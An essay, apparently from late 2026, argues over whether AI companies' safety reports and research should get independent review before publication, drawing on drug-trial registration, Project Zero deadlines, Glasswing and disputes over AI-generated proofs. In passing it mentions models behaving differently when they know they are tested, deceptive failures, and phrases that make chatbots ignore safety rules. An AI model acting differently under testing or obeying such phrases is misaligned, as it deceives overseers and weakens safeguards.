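METR's work at Anthropic mostly fits L2. For the employee survey, L1 would have meant publishing the questions and the anonymous answers with any trade secrets blacked out. A reader could then have noticed the missing answer without METR's help.

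The code also sets stricter requirements for claims when more depends on them. The strictest apply to claims that people use to decide whether to release a model or how to govern AI.

| Tier | Kind of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label guesses, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental results that guide further research | A plan written in advance, full reporting of results, materials for repeating the work |
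| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or an attempt to break the result, a report of that attempt, a disclosure level, an audit of uncertainties |
| T3 | Claims that justify releasing a model or a governance decision | All eight principles, unless a documented exception covers dangerous information |

Suppose an Anthropic researcher writes a blog post suggesting that models might behave better when they can tell someone is testing them. The post contains no experiment and nobody will release a model because of it, so it belongs in T0. The researcher should call the idea a guess, say what would count against it, and mention working for Anthropic. No outsider has to read the post first. If the researcher adds an experiment, the post moves to T1 and should include enough material for others to repeat the experiment. If the post announces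 a training method that stops models from deceiving people, it belongs in T2 and needs an independent check, even though it is still a blog post.

A risk report is T3 because the company uses it to justify keeping a model on the market. Anthropic's February report would have met some of the requirements. METR criticized it publicly and had tested Opus 4.6 separately. But METR examined the staff survey mostly through documents and summaries and did not conduct its own, so the report would probably earn only partial credit for independent verification.

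The code would also change who decides on redactions. For T3 claims, Navaie wants a formal committee with standing members and recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments. The committee would have to record who could misuse the information, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a partial release would be safe, which disclosure level applies and when it would review the decision. Its members would sign a public record of each restriction, and outsiders could appeal to a new committee. METR's November assessment included one sentence on why Anthropic had redacted evidence, but no date for reconsidering the decision or way to challenge it.

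Companies could try to avoid the strictest rules by labelling an important claim as exploratory. In response, Navaie proposes choosing some T2 and T3 claims by lottery for independent checking. This deters companies from faking the paperwork but not from mislabelling claims, because a claim filed under T0 would never enter the lottery. Someone outside the company would have to check the labels too.

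The evidence that safety research needs such a code is still thin. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. A separate scoring of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but by the paper's numbers, three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

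Navaie accepts that the code is an untested proposal, and that a company adopting it alone would pay for extra checking while its competitors did not. Conferences could address this problem by refusing papers that don't comply, and research funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets to pay teams that try to refute prominent claims. Neither measure would have much effect on risk reports, which companies fund themselves and publish on their own websites. Navaie's remaining suggestion matters more for these reports. It is to write the requirements into regulation and government purchasing rules.

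### What the law already requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to publish information about safety, and do much less to require that outsiders check it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' voluntary safety policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU), which helps explain why the laws resemble those policies.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Duty to publish | Duty to have outsiders check |
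|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | None, but companies must describe their use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed and amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the law behind it is binding | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Yes, for companies that signed its safety chapter, with exceptions |

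SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

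Two features of the Californian law, SB 53, could support outside review. First, a company must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise of outside review there becomes enforceable. However, Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the review procedure in that policy is not automatically binding. OpenAI also has a separate framework, dated May 2026, for the models that the Californian and EU rules cover. Second, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This applies to blog posts as well as formal reports, but the state can act only after publication.

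New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee the companies. Like California, New York will ask companies to explain how they use outside assessors but won't require them to use any.

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies can sign the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to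 one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

Even in the EU, companies send the full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The code asks companies to pass on outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, and to let the evaluators control the publication of their own findings. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than OpenAI's 2025 contract does, although the code still allows confidentiality agreements.

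None of these rules requires a company to have a research paper reviewed before publication. They apply to models and to statements about risk, so a study of whether chatbots harm teenagers' mental health, for example, could go on a company's website without review. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding.

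### Access, numbers and secrecy

Some critics think that reviewers who work by invitation can't be a real check. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

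METR's criticism of the February report is evidence that an invited reviewer can publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's rules on family, romantic and household ties cover some of what Gyges describes, though not friendships or shared offices. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR can't stop a release. At most, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic only if people were paying attention.

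Deep access can also fail to produce useful evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Access let METR read the employee survey, but METR recognized the survey's faults partly because it had run its own experiments on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

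Few organizations have that kind of experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent". METR did the work in every row of the first table above and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, that mistake may go undetected in several companies' safety claims. METR said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research would be automated earlier than dangerous work in fields such as biology.

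Companies can ease the shortage of reviewers by dividing a report among specialists, as Anthropic's policy allows. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Funding reviewers would draw more people into the field but make them more dependent on the companies. A fund supported by several companies or a government would reduce that problem, since no single company could punish a reviewer by withdrawing the money.

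Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because companies have some secrets worth keeping. But a company can cite public safety or competition to hide an embarrassing result, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which redactions are justified. METR's notices about redactions help because readers can see how much of the reasoning they are taking on trust. A second team with the same access could help more. If METR and another assessor read the redacted evidence separately and reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it, and the company would not have to publish more of its secrets.

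## How drug makers and software security teams publish company findings

The drug and software security industries have dealt for decades with companies that have a stake in the findings they publish. Both rely mainly on an early public record that a study or a flaw exists, a deadline for publishing the details, and a penalty for missing it. Neither usually requires a company to get outside approval before it publishes.

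### How a drug trial becomes public

Suppose a drug company tests a new antidepressant in the United States and enrols its first patient on March 1, 2027. Under US rules summarized in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the company has 21 days to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website. The entry describes the drug, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. If researchers take that measurement from the last patient on June 30, 2028, the company must post a summary of the results by June 30, 2029, even if the drug failed.

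Because a drug maker registers a trial before anyone knows the result, readers can tell if the company never publishes it. The company also can't easily replace the primary outcome with one that came out better, since readers can compare the paper with the registry entry.

Medical journals acted on trial registration before Congress did. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has told its member journals to consider a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient, a slightly stricter requirement than the law's. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reports that 12 journals had agreed to such a rule by early 2008.

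Most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 fell outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Exempt studies include the earliest safety trials, known as phase 1, and studies that only observe patients.

### Who may read or delay the paper

The doctors who ran a drug trial, the company's employees or both write the journal article about it, often with help from a professional writer whom the company pays. The doctors' contract usually gives the company time, commonly a month or two, to read the manuscript before they submit it. The company can ask them to remove confidential information, or to delay submission while it applies for a patent or while other hospitals in the same trial finish.

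The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid contracts that restrict their access to the data or their freedom to publish. A sponsor may therefore read and delay a paper but should not be able to veto it. By comparison, OpenAI's 2025 contract required outside testers to get written approval before publishing.

Journals also ask authors about payments and shareholdings, and about the sponsor's part in designing the study, analysing the data and deciding to publish. Under ICMJE's rules, an author must have contributed substantially, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. A professor who only signs a paper that a company drafted does not qualify as an author. Under Good Publication Practice, a voluntary guide for company-sponsored medical research, the company and the authors should also agree their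 roles in writing before drafting starts. The paper should name any professional writer and say who paid them.

Drug company employees still need internal clearance to publish an article about a trial. Managers can block the article, but where the reporting law applies, they can't lawfully keep the summary of results off ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers at AI companies generally have no such guarantee that an unwelcome result will be made public.

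### The antidepressant trials

The best evidence of what happens without such rules comes from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. A company seeking approval must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to rely on and how it will analyse each one. It must later submit the raw data and the results of the planned analysis, even for trials that failed.

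In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched the medical literature for articles about the same trials and wrote to the manufacturers when they found none. The table compares the FDA's judgement of each trial with what doctors could read about it.

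| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 trials in the published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did, though the drugs still worked better than a placebo.

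In the 11 trials that journal articles presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one. A referee with only the manuscript would have had little chance of noticing. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the overall bias came from companies not submitting papers and how much from journals rejecting them.

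*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, and found some improvement. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much. The journals' registration rule and the reporting law both came between the two groups of approvals, so they may have contributed to the improvement, but four drugs are too few to be sure.

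Selective publication could still be severe for newer drugs such as vilazodone. Journals published its two positive trials but none of its five negative ones. The 2022 paper lists registry numbers only for the two published trials.

### Compliance with the reporting law

Many sponsors still miss the deadline. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. The agency found that 29.6% of the trials the law very probably covers had no results on the website.

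The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Some surely do, but the agency's list also included publicly funded trials, and companies may be better than universities at filing the paperwork. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of trials of one group of diabetes drugs, found posted results for 46% of trials with industry funding and 11% of those without it. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites a survey published in 2018 in which only 35% of academic organizations had a policy on reporting results.

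The diabetes study also suggests that a legal duty to post trial results makes posting more likely. Of the 124 completed trials that the law covered, 110 (89%) had posted results, compared with 177 (26%) of the 687 it didn't cover. The two groups differed in other ways, such as where the trials took place, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The FDA has been slow to penalize offenders. It can fine them up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. The maximum fine for a full year would be about $3.7 million, a small sum for the maker of a successful drug. The agency issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, fourteen years after Congress passed the law, and in its 2026 messages it asked only for voluntary compliance.

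### Registering AI experiments

Most AI experiments differ from drug trials. A researcher working on a training method may run dozens of short experiments in a week and choose each one after seeing the results of the last. Writing a public entry for every run would take a lot of time, and nobody would read most of them.

Registration fits better when a company tests a finished product and plans to rely on the result. For a study of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, the company could say in advance how many questions it will ask, who will mark the answers and how many dangerous errors would count as a failure. If it registered ten such studies and published seven, readers would know to ask about the other three. Anthropic's staff survey in February would also have benefited from a plan that stated how to count an employee who never answered the main question.

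Such a rule would be harder to enforce in AI than in medicine. Many outsiders know when a drug trial takes place because it involves patients, hospitals and ethics boards. An AI company can run an experiment overnight on its own computers, and if the result is bad, a few employees may be the only people who ever hear of it.

No regulator holds the full data from AI companies' research. Turner and colleagues could compare journal articles with the FDA's files because companies had to give the agency their full data to sell the drugs. A register of AI studies would show that a study existed, but outsiders would still need the company to tell them what it found. A law could require companies to post results, as it does for drug trials. The FDA's experience suggests that many would comply and that someone would have to chase the rest.

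### Deadlines for fixing software

Publishing a security flaw too early can hurt people, which is the opposite of the problem with failed drug trials. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in the software of Google and other companies. For more than a decade before the team existed, its future researchers told software makers about flaws and let them choose when to publish. The team explains in a set of questions and answers (Project Zero 2019, since updated) that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

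Project Zero switched to a fixed deadline. It sends the software maker a detailed technical report, and the maker has 90 days to fix the flaw. From 2021 until November 2026, a maker that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. If the maker missed the deadline, the team normally published on day 90.

Since the summer of 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it, without the technical details. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. This is the closest software security comes to registering a trial. Readers can see that a finding exists, who is responsible for fixing it and when to expect the details.

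#### What the deadline does to each side

When the software maker chose the disclosure date, it could put off fixing a flaw while its users carried the risk. With a deadline, customers and attackers both learn of the flaw if the company doesn't fix it in time. By July 2025, software makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws on time. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years. The team had extended the deadline for only 10 flaws or groups of flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor weaknesses that were unusually hard to repair.

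The deadline also applies to the researcher who found the flaw. A researcher who can publish at any time may be tempted to do so for attention, and a software maker may press a researcher with no fixed date to keep waiting. Project Zero has a further reason for a firm rule, because its employer, Google, competes with many of the companies the team reports on. Project Zero says it follows the same reporting process as an outside researcher when it finds flaws in Google's own products.

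The system has drawbacks. Some companies have fixed the flaws Project Zero reported before other flaws that had no deadline. Publishing an unfixed flaw also gives attackers information. Project Zero has argued that this does little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes skill and money, and anyone with enough of both could find other flaws.

AI has weakened that argument by making attacks easier to build. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of when the fix arrives. The wait is now 90 days and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The first two rows of the table use fix dates from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which explains the old rule.

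| Day of the fix | Published under the old rule | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, unfixed |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, unfixed | Day 30, unfixed |
| No fix | Day 90, unfixed | Day 90, unfixed | Day 60, unfixed | Day 30, unfixed |

Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a fix before publication, whether it came on day 10 or day 89. Now each day sooner that a company releases a fix gives its users another day to install it before publication.

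Silvanovich's reasons all concern AI. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw independently, and they can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one. Software makers objected that companies might stop trying to meet an impossible deadline, which is partly why the team is shortening it in stages.

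### Too many flaws to fix

The strain is worst in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a powerful model, Mythos, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source projects and counts them on a public dashboard. The table shows Anthropic's figures for November 2, 2026.

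| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The review that drew the most attention, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted fewer fixes. It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the dashboard's ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

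KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain some of its sharp tone. The numbers are also low partly because Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November, and many maintainers had had little time to respond. Even so, by Anthropic's own figures, about seven in eight of the flaws it had reported had no known fix.

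Software maintainers have to sort real flaws from mistaken reports before they can fix anything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault. By early November, 34 of them were public. The curl project had decided that 19 of these weren't security flaws and that six were minor, and it had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public.

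A deadline can prompt a large company to hire more engineers, but an unpaid maintainer with 45 reports to read doesn't have that option. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down by May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with any project before sending it a large number of reports.

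Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) admits that the company had not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and gives the maintainers another 30 days. The same announcement cuts the normal period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The extra time may have been kind to the maintainers, but people have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect the finder not to enforce it.

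### Deadlines for findings about AI

Coordinated disclosure works well for some AI research. If researchers at one company find a phrase that makes a competitor's chatbot ignore its safety rules, they know whom to tell, and the competitor can usually change its product within weeks. Google DeepMind could apply Project Zero's rule to such findings and list each report publicly. That would give outsiders some evidence about whether the company holds back papers on competitors' weaknesses, as some of its scientists have said it does.

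Many other findings have no single party to notify. Nobody can issue a fix for the discovery that chatbots are reducing the number of entry-level jobs, and no single company can repair the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5.

A deadline is also weaker when a company studies its own model. Project Zero can put pressure on Apple because it has the information and Apple can't stop it from publishing. If Anthropic's staff find a danger in an Anthropic model, the same company has the information, is responsible for the fix and decides when to publish. An outside evaluator could set a real deadline, but only with a contract that allowed publication after a fixed number of days, even if the company objected or never released the model.

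Anthropic's ledger uses a method that is easier to borrow. Before the company reveals a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file containing the details. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the code.

An AI company could use hashes to register experiments without telling competitors what it was working on. In October, OpenAI could have posted a hash of its list of about 4,000 problems before its model tried any of them, then released the list with the results. Readers would have known that the company had not removed embarrassing failures afterwards. Hashes can't force a company to reveal a plan, though people would ask questions if it kept posting hashes without releasing the plans. They also don't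 expose experiments that the company never registered.

### Where outsiders approve in advance

In medicine, prior approval is mostly required for treating patients and selling drugs. An ethics board must approve a trial before it enrols anyone, and the FDA has 30 days to object before a company first tests a new drug on people in the United States. The agency must then approve the drug before the company can sell it, so a company that hides a trial from the FDA could be refused approval as well as fined. A journal's referees can reject a manuscript, but they cannot block or change the trial's summary on ClinicalTrials.gov.

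In software security, a company can't block Project Zero from publishing flaws in its products. Anthropic hires six outside security firms to reproduce some of the flaws it finds before it reports them. The firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false alarms. The outside check saves maintainers work, but the firms can't check flaws as fast as the model finds them, and Anthropic calls human review the slowest step.

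The closest thing to prior approval of research itself is the registered report, a type of article that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Referees assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the referees approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and meet basic standards. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that about 96% of ordinary articles reported a statistically significant result, compared with 44% of the hypotheses in registered reports. Researchers' choice of this format for riskier ideas may explain some of that gap.

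An AI company could submit its plan for the medical advice study in the same way. The referees would have to decide whether to accept the study before anyone knew whether the chatbot was safe, and the company could not use the approval only if the results were favorable. But a journal may take months to review a plan, and the company may have replaced the chatbot by then. The company could reduce that problem by getting the test approved once and running it unchanged on each new model.

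## Should independent human review be required?

Neither drug makers nor software companies generally need an outsider's approval to publish their research, so a law requiring independent review of AI companies' work before release would be unusual. It could take two forms. Under a review rule, the company would have to let outsiders examine the work and publish their findings, but it could release the work even if they objected. Under an approval rule, the outsiders could stop the release. Most objections to requiring review apply much more strongly to an approval rule.

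### The argument in four premises

The case for a requirement goes like this:

1. People act on a company's claims before anyone else can check them.
2. The company gains when people believe the claims.
3. Outside reviewers catch faults that the company's staff and software miss.
4. Catching those faults before publication is worth more than the delay and the expense.

If all four are true, companies left to themselves will do too little review, because they benefit from a quick announcement while other people bear much of the harm from a mistake.

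#### Acting before anyone has checked

Newspapers often report a company's result within hours, but a mistaken article does little harm if nobody acts on it. Critics of required review can fairly say that hardly anyone takes an irreversible step because of a theorem. A mathematician who wants to build on a new proof can read it first, or wait. Graduate students have less choice. If a company says it has solved the problem a student is working on, the student may have to decide within weeks whether to change topics.

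Safety claims fit the premise much better. People start using a model on the day the company releases it, and a hospital that buys access is unlikely to wait a year to find out whether the risk report was right.

#### What the company gains

Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main AI companies are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investment. The Star published his remarks in June in *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). By then, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had both moved closer to selling shares to the public. An impressive theorem can help a company sell shares even if the theorem never earns any money.

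University researchers also gain from their results, because departments count papers when they hire. But a university mathematician usually gets full credit only after referees have accepted the paper, while a company gets publicity at once. Companies have some reason to be careful, as Kevin Weil's deleted post about the Erdős problems shows. But fear of embarrassment works best against errors that outsiders will find quickly, and it gives a company little reason to look for a fault in a staff survey that only its employees can see.

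#### What outsiders catch

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proof in May traced its ideas to earlier papers. Proof-checking software could not have done either of these things. One objection is that human reviewers also miss many errors, and software now catches some of the errors people used to look for.

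Software has taken over only part of the job of review. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that a formalization can be as misleading as an ordinary argument. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says they recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries.

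In mathematics, the premise is still true but matters less than it did. Once Lean has accepted a proof, outside readers are mostly looking for a formal statement that doesn't match the paper's claim, a missing credit or an argument nobody can follow. They can find these after publication too. To justify requiring review, supporters have to show that finding a fault before publication prevents harm that would otherwise happen before readers noticed the fault.

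#### Whether it is worth the wait

Mathematicians who criticize the companies disagree about whether to delay publication for review. AGMAI, the independent group that advises AI companies on mathematics, wants them to release significant results as soon as possible. When AGMAI surveyed mathematicians in September, OpenAI had announced more than 100 solutions without giving details, so anyone might have been working on a problem that the company's model had already solved. Two more months of review would have prolonged the risk of wasted work. The group advises posting a preprint and then submitting it for peer review, even for a paper that a mathematician fully understands.

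The Leiden working group is more willing to accept delays. It asks mathematicians who are choosing AI tools to consider whether preserving the field's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Neither group estimates what is lost through a delay or how much harm it prevents, and both are very different for a theorem and for a new model.

### The Fields Medallists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a protest. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by September 22, according to Hairer, another original signatory.

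The signatories' main argument is about the purpose of mathematics. They write that famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies instead treat the problems as a benchmark. The signatories fear that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

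Only one passage bears directly on review before release. In it, the signatories complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. An outside reader could help with all three. But the signatories do not propose a review rule, and such a rule would not address their main complaint, that companies use up the problems students learn from. That could happen even if expert referees checked every proof and the companies fixed every citation. If that is the harm, the companies would have to attempt fewer problems or choose different ones.

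#### Nguyen, Doğan and Gowers

Proofs and Prompts published two replies a week later in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks what counts as understanding changes over time. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any one person to absorb fully, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. Nguyen therefore considers machine-generated proofs an addition to mathematicians' tools, provided that software has verified them. Finding longitude at sea once took enormous effort, and nobody regrets that satellite navigation now lets people do it without any expertise.

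That comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians are more like the engineers who maintain satellite navigation, and have to understand it, than the sailors who use it. For review, Nguyen's argument implies only that nobody needs to read a verified proof just to find out whether it is correct. The argument is not about missing credits. Nguyen also works for a company that publishes AI-generated mathematics, although that does not make the argument wrong.

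M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for a change in what universities reward. Doğan argues that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. Doğan also writes that corporations obviously have different goals from mathematicians, and that complaining about it makes the profession look naive.

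This is mainly an argument about what mathematicians should value, but it also matters for review. Universities that reward staff for publishing papers give them little reason to spend a week checking someone else's. The Harvard summit recommended changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts. If departments gave serious credit for a signed review of an AI-generated proof, companies would find it easier to recruit reviewers. Doğan's point about corporations suggests that requests will have little effect unless companies lose something by refusing.

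Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11 by writing out the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but later understood that piece of mathematics much better than if a teacher had explained it. So he accepts that people learn from problems they can't solve, but he objects to the idea that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand and others do the reverse, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

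In the same essay, Gowers discloses that OpenAI has never paid him, though it has given him early access to some models and free use of its most expensive ones. He was also one of the nine mathematicians who checked the company's May proof. Early access is valuable to someone who studies automated theorem proving, and OpenAI could withdraw it. A strict rule on independence might therefore exclude him and many of the other people best able to judge the work.

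Such ties do not always make people less critical. Gowers belongs to AGMAI, which has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before signing the declaration. By September he was writing that companies were pursuing powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society" (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Publishing reviewers' ties would probably be better than banning reviewers who have them.

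### The case against a requirement

#### Less bad news

A review requirement would apply only to research that a company chooses to publish. Suppose that outside review costs $50,000 and takes two months for each paper. A company would readily accept that for a proof that will make the front pages. It would be much less likely to accept it for a study that found its chatbot gives bad medical advice, especially if managers were already reluctant to publish the study. The requirement would then keep more bad news than good from being published, and readers would get a rosier picture of AI than they have now.

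#### Late warnings

Delaying publication is most harmful when the finding is a warning. Suppose a company's researchers discover that a popular chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and that 100 people a day follow the advice. During a 60-day review, another 6,000 people would take the drugs before the public heard about the danger.

Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring review only for reassuring claims and exempting warnings. Companies would exploit the exemption to some extent, because they gain by publicizing dangers in competitors' products. A company can also make its own model sound impressive by calling it too dangerous to release, as some scientists accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2 in 2019. Even so, a few self-serving warnings would probably do less damage than delaying genuine ones by two months.

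#### Friendly reviewers and hostile ones

A firm that reviews the same three or four companies every year has a reason to keep them happy. A legal requirement could make this problem worse by giving the firm a steady income that it could lose if the companies moved to a more lenient competitor.

Reviewers can also be too hostile. In early September, few people knew more about blowup in fluid equations than Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and they were working on problems closely related to OpenAI's. If OpenAI had needed their approval, they could have held up its paper while they finished their own. Even without a veto, they would have seen a competitor's proof before the public did. A rule that applied to every AI company might also have required Anthropic, where Alpöge works, to show his unpublished work to experts with ties to OpenAI.

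If reviewers had 30 days to comment and the company could then publish regardless, a hostile reviewer could delay a paper by a month at most. The company could protect its claim to priority by posting a hash of the paper before sending it to anyone. It is harder to prevent reviewers from coming to serve the company's interests, but it helps if someone other than the company chooses the reviewer and if the reviewer signs a public report.

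#### Readers who find mistakes for free

Thousands of readers can check a proof after it is published, compared with perhaps two reviewers beforehand. In October, OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Requiring review before publication would make everyone wait months for a check that volunteers will do in a week.

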